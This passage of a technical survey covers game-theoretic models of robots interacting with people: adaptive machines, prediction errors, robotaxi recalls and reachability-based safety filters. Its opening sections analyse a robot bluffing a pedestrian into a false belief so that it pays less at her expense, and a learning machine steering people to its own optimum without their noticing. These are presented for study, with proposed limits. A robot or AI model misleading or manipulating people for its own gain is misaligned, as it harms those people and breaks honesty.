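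This happens at the crossing if the pair meet twice. Suppose the pedestrian starts with the correct belief, a = 1, and presses 0.667. The robot presses 0.933 instead of its usual 0.667, which brings the total to 1.6, the most they can press without touching. She concludes that a is 1.2 and presses only 0.533 the next time. The bluff raises the robot's cost by 0.036 at the first meeting and lowers it by 0.047 at the second, a net reduction of 0.011. Her cost rises both times, by 0.089 and then 0.027.

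In a milder example from Li and colleagues' furniture test, a simulated person and a robot carried a table, and the robot did not know the person's preferred angle for it. When the table started close to that angle, the person's best plan was to continue the task and leave the robot's belief wrong for longer than in the baseline. This saved effort and harmed nobody. But if the roles were reversed, the same calculation could lead a robot to leave a worker mistaken about its aims whenever correcting her took more effort than it saved.

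A positive weight on being understood makes misleading people less attractive to the robot, but it may still do so if the gain is large enough. A designer could go further and forbid any action that leaves the person's estimate less accurate than the ordinary equilibrium action would. At the crossing, this would rule out the press of 0.933. To apply the rule, the robot would still need a good model of how she learns.

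A robot can also influence people to reveal information they would prefer to keep to themselves. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot plays hide-and-seek against a human-controlled opponent. It simulates the opponent's possible moves and its own replies, then steers towards situations where the opponent's next choice will reveal their goal. This is reasonable in a game, but the limits on probing discussed earlier apply when the robot interacts with a pedestrian.

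### How people adapt to a machine that adapts to them

These methods all need a model of how people learn. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* proposes that people start with an inaccurate idea of what a robot can do and adapt only partly to the robot, and uses this model to decide when the robot should show its capabilities. When several learners adapt to each other, however, theory alone does not predict the outcome. *Game theory, learning, and control systems* notes that the result can be a Nash equilibrium, a preference for some equilibria over others, or chaos, depending on the game and the learning rule.

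Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this in three online experiments, each with 20 different participants. A participant moved a cursor left or right and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height showed the participant's cost, which also depended on a number that the machine chose and the participant never saw. The machine had its own cost, partly in conflict with the participant's.

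In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its number in small steps to lower its own cost, at one of seven speeds. With a fixed or slowly changing machine, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium. With the fastest machine, they ended up near the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the person leads. If the machine barely reacts, the bar shows the effect of the cursor alone, so the person finds a best response to the machine's current action. If the machine reacts at once, the bar shows the effect of each cursor movement after the machine has responded, so the person becomes the leader without having to know that there is another player.

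In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to changes in its behaviour, then chose the best rule for itself given those reactions. It repeated this ten times. Play moved towards a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each player correctly anticipates how the other would react. The shift was statistically significant in people's reactions to the machine but not in the cursor positions.

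In the third experiment, the machine replied to each cursor position h with L·h and searched for the slope L that gave it the lowest cost. It tried two slightly different slopes in consecutive trials, then moved L toward whichever gave it the lower cost. The search started at L = 1. At L = 5/11, the cursor position that minimises the person's cost is zero, which was the machine's target. By the end, the machine's cost was statistically indistinguishable from its lowest possible value. The machine never estimated the person's cost function.

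The cost functions give these values at the predicted outcomes:

| Machine's learning rule | Predicted outcome | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts slowly or not at all | Nash equilibrium | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Best-responds at once | Stackelberg, person leads | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Best-responds to estimated reactions | Consistent conjectural variations | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tunes its own reactions to lower its cost | Machine's optimum | 0.096 | 0 |

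The machine did worse when it estimated people's reactions than when it simply responded to them. The rule that gave the machine its best possible outcome raised the person's cost compared with the Stackelberg equilibrium where that experiment began, but the person still did better than at the Nash equilibrium and might well have noticed nothing wrong.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment with two-dimensional actions and 30 people per version. Play again approached the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly and the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium when it adapted quickly. In another version, people also saw a small map of what their cost would be at nearby cursor positions, which moved them towards the Nash equilibrium. The map showed costs for the machine's current action and left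 out how the machine would react, so people who followed it were best-responding instead of leading.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that a machine's learning rule can determine which equilibrium people reach, at least when they have clear feedback and time to explore. Participants had many trials of 20 to 40 seconds each and a continuous display of their own cost. A pedestrian near a robot has a few seconds, no display, and no safe way to try out different ways of walking in front of it. The results apply better to someone who works with the same robot every day.

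### Beliefs about beliefs

Once each player allows for what the other believes, there is no obvious place to stop. The pedestrian's press depends on what she thinks a is, on what she thinks the robot thinks b is, on what she thinks the robot thinks she thinks a is, and so on. At the crossing, repeated substitution of one best response into the other gives

u_H = b − c·(her estimate of a) + c²·(her estimate of the robot's estimate of b) − c³·(the next belief) + …

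With c = 0.5, the weights on these beliefs are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. An error of 0.1 in the fourth belief changes her press by only about 0.006, so the robot loses little by ignoring the beliefs beyond it. At the narrower crossing, where c is 1.5, the weights grow at each level until she or the robot reaches the limit of standing still. The level at which the robot stops reasoning can then determine who it expects to go first.

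The exact solution, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires everyone's strategies and beliefs to be consistent with each other. In 2020, Chen and colleagues noted that researchers had demonstrated a general method for computing some of these equilibria only on games with two agents and two steps. Practical methods therefore limit how many levels of beliefs about beliefs they model. Ordinary cost estimation stops at the first level by assuming that the person knows the robot's cost. Chen and colleagues use a common belief, a single set of probabilities that everybody holds and updates from the same observations, so nobody has to guess what others believe.

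N-PACE also relies on shared estimates, but only when it learns. When it chooses an action, it solves the game as though the other agent knew its true parameter. This is why each player pressed 1.067 in the first meeting in the earlier table. If the pedestrian had allowed for the robot's belief that b was 0.4, she would have expected it to press 0.267 and would have pressed 0.867 herself.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) limits mutual reasoning to one round in games where a robot helps a person reach a goal that only the person knows. Both know what the robot believed at the start, so the person can work out what it believes now and choose actions that make the goal clear.

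People also seem to stop after a few steps of reasoning about each other, as level-k models assume, so a robot may predict a person better by assuming a short chain of reasoning than a long one. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* reports that players also try to infer how many steps their opponent is taking.

Chasnov and colleagues saw no endless regress in their experiments and suggest that the limited computing power of both people and machines may explain why. But they add that if people learn to reason at the machine's level, the machine can move up another level. They argue that because machines keep gaining computing power and data, it may be necessary to limit what a machine's algorithm can do where its goals conflict with people's.

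## What happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong

A robot that stops after a few levels of reasoning about beliefs accepts a small error on purpose. Larger errors come from a wrong model of the person. At the crossing, with a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, suppose the robot wrongly thinks the pedestrian is in little hurry, with b = 0.4. It solves that game, presses 1.067 and expects her to edge back by 0.133, which would give it a cost of −0.569. But she presses 0.667, her equilibrium action in the true game. The total is 1.733, above the 1.6 at which they touch, and the robot's cost rises to −0.142.

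If the robot makes an equally large mistake in the other direction and thinks b = 1.6, it presses only 0.267. She presses 0.667 as before, so the total is a harmless 0.933. The robot's cost is again −0.142. Its best response to her press was 0.667, and it missed that by 0.4 both times, pressing too hard the first time and too little the second. Because its cost is quadratic, either miss adds 0.08. A designer who looked only at the robot's cost could not tell which mistake ends in contact.

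In both cases, the robot's cost function for her has the right form and a wrong number in it. Other errors would survive even a perfect estimate of b:

- Her cost may contain a term that the robot's model lacks. Suppose she slows to 0.2 whenever there is a puddle on the far side, and the model has no puddles. She will seem hurried on dry days and relaxed on wet ones.
- The robot may be wrong about what she knows, as with the pedestrian who took it for a timid robot and pressed 1.067. The collision in Fisac and colleagues' simulated merge was probably an error of this kind, since the car assumed that the driver would anticipate its plan.
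- The two may play different equilibria. At the narrower crossing, where c is 1.5, each can expect the other to wait.
- She may not be optimising at all, at least where the robot is concerned. Someone reading her phone presses 1 whatever the robot does.

### Predicted cost and actual cost

The game-to-real gap puts these errors on one scale. In *Game-to-Real Gap*, every player solves its own version of the game and then carries out its own part of the solution. Write u^(R) for the pair of presses that the robot predicts, and u° for the pair that actually occurs. The robot's gap is

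J_R(u°) − J_R(u^(R))

Both terms use the robot's true cost, which it knows. At the crossing, the formula reduces to

gap = c · (robot's press) · (her actual press − the press it expected)

A positive gap means that the encounter went worse for the robot than it predicted. The last two rows are for the narrower crossing:

| Error | Robot's press | Her expected press | Her actual press | Total | Expected cost | Actual cost | Gap |
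|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot thinks b = 0.4 | 1.067 | −0.133 | 0.667 | 1.733 | −0.569 | −0.142 | 0.427 |
| Robot thinks b = 1.6 | 0.267 | 1.467 | 0.667 | 0.933 | −0.036 | −0.142 | −0.107 |
| Each thinks the other's drive is 0.4 | 1.067 | −0.133 | 1.067 | 2.133 | −0.569 | 0.071 | 0.640 |
| No puddle in the model | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.867 | −0.222 | −0.378 | −0.156 |
| She thinks the robot is timid | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.067 | 1.733 | −0.222 | −0.089 | 0.133 |
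| She is reading her phone | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 1.667 | −0.222 | −0.111 | 0.111 |
| Both expect the other to wait | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | −0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| Both expect the other to go | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The gap is a poor measure of danger on its own. When the robot touches the phone reader, the gap is only 0.111 because the crossing game adds no penalty for contact. Adding a collision penalty to the robot's cost would fix that. The problem in the last row is harder to fix. Both players stand still and never cross, but the gap is zero because a robot that doesn't move predicts its own cost perfectly.

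### When a small disagreement is enough

The wrong estimates of b in the table are off by 0.6, so it is hardly surprising that the gaps are large. *Game-to-Real Gap* proves something less obvious: in some games, the gap can be as large as you like even if the players disagree by as little as you like. The proof concerns quadratic network games, in which player i has the cost

J_i = ½u_i² − u_i·(Σ P_ij·u_j + ε_i)

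Here ε_i is player i's own drive, and P_ij sets how strongly player j's action encourages (if positive) or hinders (if negative) player i. The crossing is a two-player example in which both P values are −0.5 and the drives are a and b.

The proof uses three players in a ring, each of whom gets encouragement of strength γ from one neighbour. If each player has a drive of 0.99 but thinks the other two have a drive of 1, each player's gap is 0.009 at γ = 0.5. The gap grows to 0.06 at γ = 0.9, 0.66 at γ = 0.99 and 6.6 at γ = 0.999, with no upper limit as γ approaches 1. When γ is close to 1, encouragement comes back round the ring almost as strong as it started, so the small error in the drives is added again on every lap. A second proof shows the same for players who agree about the drives but disagree slightly about P.

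In matrix form, the equilibrium is

u = (I − P)⁻¹·ε

where I is the identity matrix. If I − P is nearly singular, meaning that it almost has no inverse, the inverse contains very large numbers, and these multiply any error in ε.

This happens at the crossing when c is close to 1, because the two best-response lines are then almost parallel and a slight shift in one moves the equilibrium a long way. At c = 0.99, a robot that estimates b as 0.99 instead of 1 presses 1.0 and expects the pedestrian to stand still, but she presses 0.503, and the gap is 0.497. This error of 0.01 makes the prediction worse than an error of 0.6 did at the original crossing.

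It would be wrong to conclude that every encounter is this fragile. The same error of 0.01 at the original crossing gives a gap of only 0.0045. The proofs fix the size of the disagreement first and then look for a game that is sensitive enough. If the players agree on P and only their estimates of the drives differ, by at most δ, there is an upper limit:

gap ≤ δ·‖ε^(i)‖·Σ‖P_ij‖ / σ²

ε^(i) stands for all the drives as player i estimates them, and σ is the smallest singular value of I − P, which measures how far the matrix is from being singular. It is 0.5 at the original crossing and 0.01 when c is 0.99. For any particular game, the limit shrinks to zero along with the disagreement.

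The gaps also can't grow without limit unless the players' actions can. In the ring with γ = 0.999, each player presses nearly 1,000 and expects a cost of about −497,000, so a gap of 6.6 is tiny by comparison. At the crossing, the gap keeps growing as c approaches 1 only because the robot expects the pedestrian to retreat ever faster. If neither player can press below zero, underestimating her drive by 0.01 never produces a gap much above 0.5. That is still nearly all the gain the robot expected, so a narrow crossing where each player strongly hinders the other deserves more caution than a wide one.

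A robot in a crowd may do better to first learn the costs of someone other than the person with the most influence on everybody else. *Game-to-Real Gap* gives a ten-player example in which one player overestimates another's drive by 1. The gap is 3.111 if the mistake concerns the most influential player, but 3.783 if it concerns a less influential player whose connections overlap more with those of the player making the mistake.

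### Errors that build up over time

Replanning gives a robot many chances to recover from a bad prediction, but it can also repeat the same mistake at every step. Yıldırım, Collins and Ferguson (2026), in *Stability Despite Misalignment*, give an example that resembles the shared table. Two agents control a single number x, which should be zero:

x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t)

If neither agent acts, x shrinks by a fifth at each step. Both agents replan at every step by solving a three-step open-loop game. Each knows its own cost function but is wrong about the other's. For instance, the first agent believes that the second penalizes deviations from zero 22 times as heavily as it really does.

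x would be multiplied by 0.712 at each step if both agents used the first agent's version of the game, and by 0.730 if both used the second agent's. Either way, it would settle faster than if they did nothing. But when each agent uses its own version, x is multiplied by 1.278 at each step, even though both agents always predict that it will shrink. Starting from 1, it reaches 11.6 after ten steps and stops growing only at about 309, where the agents' predictions run into the limits on their actions.

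The cause is a term in both agents' cost functions that assigns a lower cost to pushing against the other agent than to pushing with it. Each agent expects the other to correct x strongly, so each pushes the wrong way to lower its own cost, and neither corrects x.

The shared table has no such term, and wrong models do much less harm there. Suppose the robot and the worker replan with a two-step open-loop game before every push. However wrong they are about how much the other dislikes drift, each always pushes towards the line, and by less than the whole drift. Their combined push is therefore less than twice the drift, so the table always ends up closer to the line. For example, if the drift is 1 and each believes the other will not help at all, the robot pushes 0.6 and the worker 0.727. The table overshoots to −0.327, which they then correct.

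Yıldırım and colleagues also derive a conservative condition that guarantees stability when the agents' models differ. In their simulation of two competing firms, they made each firm's model of its rival steadily worse, from 0 (correct) to 1 (badly wrong). The condition guaranteed stability only up to about 0.48, but the market price remained stable near its normal level up to about 0.84. To check the condition, a designer needs every agent's model, including its mistakes, which is feasible for two robots from cooperating manufacturers but not for a robot interacting with a stranger.

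### Mispredictions on the road

Accident reports and recall filings describe wrong predictions by real vehicles. They do not identify a game solver in any of these vehicles, so they are not evidence that a particular game-theoretic method failed.

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, had to get around sandbags before turning right. The test driver saw a bus approaching from behind but believed it would stop or slow down, according to the accident report quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley*. The car pulled out at 2 miles per hour and hit the side of the bus, which was going straight at 15 miles per hour (Valvur, 2016, *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*). Nobody was hurt. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said Google had also thought the bus would slow down.

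Google thought the bus driver expected the car to stay put. If so, each expected the other to give way, as in the crossing example. The car's human supervisor also expected the bus to yield, so software that imitated human judgement better might not have prevented the collision. Google later changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In this report's terms, it gave their drivers a different cost parameter.

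A robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made the opposite error in a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A car was edging out of a driveway, perpendicular to the unoccupied robotaxi's path. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep coming, so it slowed and steered right, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The other driver stopped to let it through, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car. No one was injured. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. In its filing with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" and said that the problem arose only above 40 miles per hour.

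Overestimating the other player's drive was the safe mistake at the crossing but not here, apparently because the robotaxi steered towards space it expected the other car to leave. Its confidence also mattered, because a planner that had kept some probability on the car stopping would have had a reason to brake earlier. Similarly, in Jain and colleagues' trials, using the full posterior led to fewer simulated collisions than using a single guess.

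An earlier Zoox recall, 25E019, concerned too much caution. On 24 April 2024, a test vehicle in Las Vegas braked needlessly hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, the software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle approaching quickly from behind between lanes. The vehicle braked hard, and the motorcycle hit it. According to NHTSA's published chronology, Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and the consequences minor. NHTSA's investigation found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). A protective override, the subject of the next section, therefore has to account for people behind the robot as well as those in front.

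Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 after some of them stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted others' intentions. A car waiting for the bus would predict that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. In game-theoretic terms, the software modeled the bus as a player whose objective was to get moving. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and said it had updated every car by 17 November 2025.

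The fix may not have been enough. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes continued reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after the date of the fix. If the inquiry confirms this, either the fix did not fully correct the misprediction Waymo identified, or that misprediction was not the only cause.

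Two other cases from 2026 are less clear. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars may have failed to recognise a gesture rather than wrongly predicted what the officer would do. In January, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. The car could not have estimated the child's cost function before seeing the child, although a cautious planner can allow for people who may be hidden.

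Many robotaxi recalls do not involve predicting people. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded lanes. Manufacturers submit these filings to describe individual faults, so they cannot show how often cars mispredict people or whether cars do so more often than human drivers.

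### Noticing that no cost in the model fits

The estimator of a pedestrian's hurry always returns some value of b, even for the woman who avoids puddles. Keeping a full posterior does not solve this. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so one of them can end up much more probable than the rest even if all of them are bad.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add a check on how well even the best hypothesis explains the person. Designers usually fix β, the inverse temperature in the noisy-rationality formula, in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the cost parameter:

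p(θ, β | u_H) ∝ P(u_H | θ, β) · p(θ, β)

If some θ explains the person's actions well, β is high for that θ. If none does, her actions look like noise and β is low for every θ. Once the method has fixed the overall size of θ, the robot can treat β as its confidence in the model.

In the crossing example, the pedestrian's cost is quadratic, so the noisy-rationality formula gives a normal distribution around her best response, with variance 1/β. Suppose the robot always presses 0.667. For a pedestrian whose b is 1 and whose slips are typically about 0.03, β is about 1,100. The pedestrian who avoids puddles presses 0.667 on dry days and 0.2 on wet ones. If half the days are wet, the best single value of b is 0.767, which predicts a press of 0.433. Her actual press differs from this prediction by 0.233 every time, so β drops to about 18.

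With β fixed at 1,100, the robot would predict with near certainty that she will press between 0.37 and 0.49, and it would be wrong every day. With β at 18, it predicts a range of about 0 to 0.9, which covers both kinds of day. Its model still doesn't include puddles, but the wider range makes it leave more room.

The check needs several observations, since any single press fits some value of b exactly. It can also miss an error altogether. A larger b perfectly fits the presses of the pedestrian who thinks the robot is timid, so the robot would be highly confident in the wrong explanation.

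Bobu and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee past a laptop to a table. They assumed that people who guide or correct the arm do not reason about its reactions, so the interaction was not a game. The robot's model had cost terms for efficient movement, height above the table and distance from the laptop.

Twelve people first guided the arm by hand. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right θ with high confidence. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the model did not include, confidence was correctly low for every θ.

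Two further tests were less successful. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The model's ideal path drops to table height at once, but people lowered the arm gradually, so a single demonstration fit poorly and gave low confidence even though the model had the right term. Combining all 12 demonstrations gave the right answer. Low confidence can therefore mean that the model lacks a term, or only that people do not move as it predicts.

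Bobu and colleagues also made a faster version for corrections, where someone pushes the arm while it is moving. It compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known cost terms by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ·(‖push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on her effort. If she pushes with a strength of 5, β is 24 times as high when a push of 4.9 would have had the same effect as when a push of 1 would have. For example, a person who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly. She could have lowered it that much with far less effort, so the robot infers that she probably wanted something else. It then changes its estimate of θ only to the extent that it thinks its model explains the push.

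Another 12 people compared this version with one that kept β fixed and learned from every push. In the half of the tasks where the model lacked the term that people were asked to correct, the new version ended up significantly closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001). When the model had the right term, the two versions did equally well. People also noticed less unwanted learning with the new version, but they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push it cannot explain avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn what the person meant.

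*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun et al., 2021) applies the same idea to games. The robot solves two Stackelberg games, one in which the person leads and one in which she follows, and estimates her role and β together. Suppose the robot at the crossing presses 0.8. A follower would press 0.6 and a leader 1.0. If the person presses 0.2, even the closer prediction is off by 0.4, and the best-fitting β is only about 6. The robot then stops relying on either game and prepares for anything she could physically do.

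Estimating β as well as θ catches some errors that estimating θ alone would miss, such as when a person is distracted and not reacting to the robot. But a low β does not identify the cause. The person may have an unmodelled reason for her actions, may misunderstand the robot, or may just be clumsy, and the best remedy depends on the cause. More caution is a reasonable first response in all of these cases.

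The person's behaviour may also become harder or easier to explain during an encounter. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore lets both β and the person's goal change over time. Its example is a grocery shopper who may walk straight to one shelf and then wander to another.

At a workbench, asking the person is a better option for the robot than acting cautiously. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that measures how much each feature of the task varies between a person's demonstrations, then compares this with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter. If a feature's importance is still unclear, the robot explains this in plain language and asks for more demonstrations to clarify it.

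Asking questions helps when the robot has the right list of features but hasn't identified which ones matter. It helps less when the model is missing a cost term, because the robot can ask only about features already on its list. Bobu and colleagues' check can reveal that something is missing, but a person still has to work out what it is and add it to the model.

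## Safety checks that rely less on the model of the person

A safety filter lets the robot follow its usual planner, but overrides the planner's action when that action could lead to a collision the robot could not avoid. The filter needs limits on how the person can move, but no estimate of what the person wants. The robot may therefore still be able to tell whether it has time to stop, even when it cannot work out why the person is behaving unexpectedly.

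### Preparing for anything she could do

The strictest filters treat the person as an adversary in a zero-sum game, as though she were trying to cause a collision. Engineers solve this game with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which takes its name from the equation behind its continuous-time version. It gives every state x a safety value V(x), the smallest margin that will occur from that state onwards if the robot does its best and the person does her worst. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes it for discrete time steps:

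V(x) = min{ g(x), max_{u_R} min_{u_H} V(f(x, u_R, u_H)) }

The function g(x) is the current margin, and a negative value means a collision. For each robot action, the inner minimum finds the human action that leads to the worst next state. The maximum then picks the robot action whose worst next state is least bad. The outer minimum keeps the smaller of the current and future margins, because a wide gap later does not undo a collision now. Since V appears on both sides, a computer starts with V = g and applies the formula repeatedly, extending the prediction by one step each time, until the values stop changing.

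Suppose the robot and the worker carry their table down a corridor, and it hits a wall if it drifts more than 1 from its line, so g(x) = 1 − |x|. The robot can push by at most 0.3 per step and the worker by at most 0.5. If the table starts on its line, V is 0.5 for a horizon of one step, 0.3 for two, 0.1 for three and −0.1 for four. The worker can push 0.2 more per step than the robot can counter, so no state is safe forever, and a filter cannot protect the table if the worker wants to hit the wall.

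If the worker's pushes stay within 0.2, the robot can always undo them, so every position between the walls is safe. Up to a drift of 0.5, the filter does not need to intervene, because the table stays within the limit even if the robot and the worker both push outwards as hard as they can. At 0.9, the robot has to push inwards by at least 0.1, and the filter overrides any plan that does less. Most such filters likewise leave the planner alone inside the safe set and take over at its edge.

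The same approach substantially raises the robot's cost at the crossing, where the robot and the pedestrian touch if their presses total more than 1.6. If she may press up to 1.4, the robot may press at most 0.2, so the filter cuts its equilibrium press of 0.667 to 0.2. If she plays her own equilibrium press of 0.667, the robot's cost rises from −0.222 to −0.113. If the robot instead assumes she will stay below 0.8, it may press up to 0.8, and the filter does not change its equilibrium press. But if she then presses 1.0, the robot touches her whether it presses 0.8 or 0.667.

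### Adjusting the limits to the person

In the 2021 method of Tian and colleagues, the robot observes the other driver to decide how far to trust its model of her. It estimates whether she is acting as leader or follower and how well the game explains her driving, and uses both estimates to predict her possible trajectories. It discards those with a probability below 0.001 and finds the strongest acceleration, braking and steering among the rest. These become her limits in a zero-sum game that looks two seconds ahead. The limits are narrow while she drives as the game predicts and widen when she does not, because more trajectories then remain plausible.

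In simulation, the researchers compared this filter with one that always allowed for every possible action. The table gives the percentage of time steps in which each filter overrode the planner:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, fixed limits | Roundabout, adjusted limits | Motorway, fixed limits | Motorway, adjusted limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
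| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these runs ended in a collision, though there were only 20 for each combination. Two further tests show that the method needs both the game and the check on whether the game fits. Without the check, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. When the game was replaced by a model in which drivers do not react to the robot, the method overrode the planner 24.7% of the time, even with a driver who played the game.

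Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real cars, treating one car in each as the robot. The adjusted filter marked far fewer states as unsafe than the fixed one, and the cars entered those states less often. But even a filter given in advance the strongest actions the other car would take was more cautious than the real drivers. The researchers attribute this to the zero-sum assumption and the way they set the limits. A recorded driver cannot react to an override, so the replay measures how often the filter would have intervened, but not what would have happened next.

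Some evidence from real pedestrians supports adjusting to how well a model fits. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes a quadcopter demonstration using a simpler model that assumes people walk towards a goal without reacting to the robot. With the inverse temperature β fixed at 20, confident but wrong predictions led to a collision. When the robot estimated β as it flew, it avoided a pedestrian who turned unexpectedly.

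### Influencing people only with a way out

A worst-case filter also blocks useful influence, such as nudging towards a gap so that another driver opens it. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, allow this when the robot has a safe alternative if the person does not respond. Their method, SLIDE, adds the robot's goal to the recursion:

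V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max_{u_R} min_{u_H} V(f(x, u_R, u_H)) } }

Here ℓ(x) is zero or more once the robot has reached its goal. The extra maximum means the robot succeeds if it is already there or can still get there, and the outer minimum still requires it to be safe throughout. (The original uses the opposite signs, which swaps every maximum and minimum.) A neural network predicts the person's motion for a given robot plan, and the inner minimum covers only the actions that are plausible under its prediction.

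In the test, two simulated arms reached for mugs and bottles on a table. The simulated person switched to the other kind of object when she thought the robot wanted the same kind as she did. These are the results of 1,000 trials per method:

| Robot's policy | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety rule | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
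| Worst case | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE had 19 collisions and the worst-case policy had 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain in speed is clearer. Most of it came from predicting how the person would respond to the robot's plan, since predictions that didn't take the plan into account saved only a tenth of a second.

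SLIDE also coped with a person who never changed her mind, with collisions in 1.8% of trials. The rate rose to 3.8% against someone who always went for the object she thought the robot wanted. She does the opposite of what the network learned to expect, so her actions can fall outside the limits. The ordinary "person" followed the same hand-written rule used to train the network, so real people may be harder to influence than these results suggest.

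### Counting on what the robot will learn

A worst-case filter also assumes that the robot will never know more about the person than it does now. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accounts for the robot's future learning by adding its beliefs to the state. In its example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be on foot, moving at up to 2 metres per second, or on a Segway, moving at up to 8 metres per second in one direction. The car prepares for each possibility unless its probability falls below a threshold, and prepares for it again if the probability rises back above the threshold. Because the car accounts for what it will learn, it can drive faster now if the person would have to reveal a Segway before it became dangerous.

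The simulated adversary can exploit this by hiding whether she is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. In one run, she alternated between the two ways of moving. The car steered left, which prompted a movement that revealed she was a pedestrian. The car then passed in front of her.

The guarantee depends on the person never doing something that could be explained only by a possibility the car has set aside. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. In a simplified version that they could solve almost exactly, the car had no failures in 1,000 trials when the hypothesis held, and took 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 for the worst-case policy. When the person violated the hypothesis, the car failed in 3.3% of trials, while the worst-case policy still never failed.

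The full version was too large for that, so the researchers trained neural networks for the car and the adversary against each other. In the next table, "failed" means that the car hit the person or left the road, and "unfinished" also includes running out of time after 10 seconds:

| Simulated person | Worst case: failed | Worst case: unfinished | With learning: failed | With learning: unfinished |
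|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, obeys the hypothesis | 22.3% | 84.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Deceptive, breaks the hypothesis | 8.1% | 84.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial, ignores the car's beliefs | 7.4% | 81.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Noisily rational | 5.2% | 54.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The last row is closest to how an ordinary pedestrian behaves. The worst-case policy left more than half of those trials unfinished and failed ten times as often as the policy that accounted for future learning. But the second row shows a serious weakness in the learning policy, which failed in over a third of trials when a capable deceiver violated the hypothesis.

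### What the guarantees assume

A correct worst-case policy should not fail if it starts from a safe state. *Deception Game*'s worst-case policy probably failed because the networks only approximate the solution, although some of the random starts may have been states from which no action by the car could prevent failure. A safety value holds only for "specified dynamics, actuation limits, constraints, and disturbance assumptions", as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it.

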